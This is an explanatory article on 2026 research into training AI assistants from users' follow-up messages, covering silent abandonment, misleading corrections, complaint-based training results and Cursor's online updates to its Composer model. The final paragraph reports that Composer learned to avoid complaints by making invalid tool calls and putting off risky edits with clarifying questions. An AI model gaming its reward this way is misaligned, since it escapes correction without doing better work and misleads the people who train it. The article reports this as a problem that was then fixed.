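Both papers mainly count objections and sort them by type. Neither compares a developer's first response to a bug with the same developer's fourth. The SWE-chat sessions are public, so researchers could pick out runs of messages about one bug and label each message as a judgement, a correction or an explanation. But the worst runs may be missing, because developers who abandon the agent's work don't commit the session logs. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if another 20% of sessions had been abandoned and scored zero, the average success rating would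 fall from 73 to 59 out of 100.

### Users who leave and requests that are hard

A program that learns from follow-up messages learns nothing from users who don't send one. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used an AI model to look for failures in 100,000 WildChat conversations. The model flagged a failure in 63% of them. In 79% of those, the user gave no clear sign that anything was wrong, and the failure was plainly visible from the user's messages in only 12%. The most common pattern was an abrupt, unexplained end to the conversation.

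These figures probably exaggerate how often dissatisfied people leave in silence. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message and so could not have complained about the reply, and satisfied people also leave without commenting. Among conversations with more than one user message, the invisible share fell to 50%. That share is still large, and it creates the same missing-data bias as when a salad robot's trainers stop pressing "bad".

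The feedback users do give can also mislead a program, because a detailed correction doesn't always mean the reply was bad. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The first recipe may have been a good answer to the original question. The researchers asked an AI model which pieces of negative feedback should apply to everyone who makes the same request, and it judged that only 47.9% should. A human annotator checked a sample of its decisions and agreed with most of them.

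The two problems can combine. Suppose 100 people ask for a pasta recipe and get one with cheese. Ninety cook it and never write back, while ten reply that they wanted it vegan. A program that learns only from the follow-ups receives ten complaints and no praise, and may start leaving out the cheese for everyone.

Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* that a program should distinguish between feedback on one action, a misunderstood goal and a general preference. Asking the user a question first, for example about dietary needs, would often show which one they mean. But in SWE-chat, the agent Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

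### How much a correction adds to "wrong"

In the 2026 study, Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested how much different kinds of feedback help an assistant repair a reply. They planted errors in answers to 500 difficult requests, for example by swapping cause and effect or leaving out a vital detail. They then asked two models to improve the answers, with or without simulated user feedback.

| Feedback given | Errors fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Errors fixed by Qwen3-8B |
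|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Just saying "wrong" helped, but a full correction helped the smaller model about three times as much. A user whose assistant keeps missing its own mistake therefore has good reason to supply the correction instead of only saying the answer is wrong. The stronger model could find most of the errors without help, so the user gained less from the extra effort. Each model made only one attempt, so the experiment doesn't show whether a correction still helps after several have failed.

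### Training on follow-up messages

In their earlier study, Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained three models on 8,448 examples in which users had praised the reply. A person who compared answers without knowing which model wrote them preferred the trained versions in 69% to 81.5% of cases. But the original versions had not yet been trained to chat, so training on almost any reasonable chat replies might have helped.

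Liu and colleagues found that requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because some users praised the model for harmful replies it should have refused to give. This made praise risky to learn from, so the researchers concentrated on complaints.

GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, wrote new replies to requests that had drawn complaints. In one version it saw the complaint, and in another it saw only the request. It also answered randomly chosen requests, so that the value of complaints could be separated from the value of copying a better model. Two smaller models were then trained on 20,000 examples of each kind. The table gives the results for WildChat, where higher scores are better.

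| Training replies | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| To random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| To requests that drew complaints, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| To the same requests, complaint shown | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Training with the complaints gave the best results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions, but the worst results of the three training sets on WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests. Vicuna scored lower on WildBench than it had before this training.

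Liu and colleagues suggest that users already state clearly what they want in WildBench requests, whereas learning from complaints teaches a model to guess at unspoken wishes. This is plausible because the training method treats the revised reply as the right answer to the *original* request, so a model would learn to give a vegan recipe to someone who had only asked for pasta.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues instead blame the AI models that judged the answers. They looked at cases where Gemini 3 Flash had fixed a planted error only when given feedback. A stronger AI judge preferred the corrected answer in 54.6% of these cases, apparently because it missed the same errors and was swayed by style. The figure for real complaints was 34%, but this is weaker evidence because the test of whether a complaint had been resolved agreed poorly with a human annotator.

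The judges' blind spot is probably real, but it doesn't fully explain the losses. Liu and colleagues used the same AI judge with the same instructions for both benchmarks, so a general bias against corrected answers should have lowered the MT-Bench scores too, but those went up. The later study also revised only individual replies and didn't train any models on them.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a different way to train a model on a user's next message, without anyone having to label the message or write a better reply. Suppose a model began a summary with "The article covers", and the user replied that they wanted only the conclusion. When the model recalculates the word probabilities for its old summary with that message included in its input, the probability of "covers" might fall from 40% to 5%, while that of "concludes" rises from 10% to 60%. Training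 moves the probabilities the model gives without the message towards the revised ones.

Training on WildChat in this way improved results on standard tests of alignment and instruction following, without making other abilities worse. These results are better than Liu and colleagues', perhaps because the model isn't trained to imitate another model's rewritten replies. But the method could still apply one user's preferences to everyone, and wanting only the conclusion may be as unusual as wanting vegan pasta.

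Companies also train models on such reactions from people using their products. Cursor, which makes coding software, updates its Composer model from users' responses in cycles of about five hours. When it compared versions on live users, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, and the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%. The second figure matters because complaints would also fall if frustrated users gave up.

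The model also learned to avoid complaints without doing better work. According to an online course by Daily Dose of DS, Cursor reported that Composer made invalid tool calls, which spared it negative rewards, and put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor then counted the invalid calls as failures and changed how it rewarded questions.
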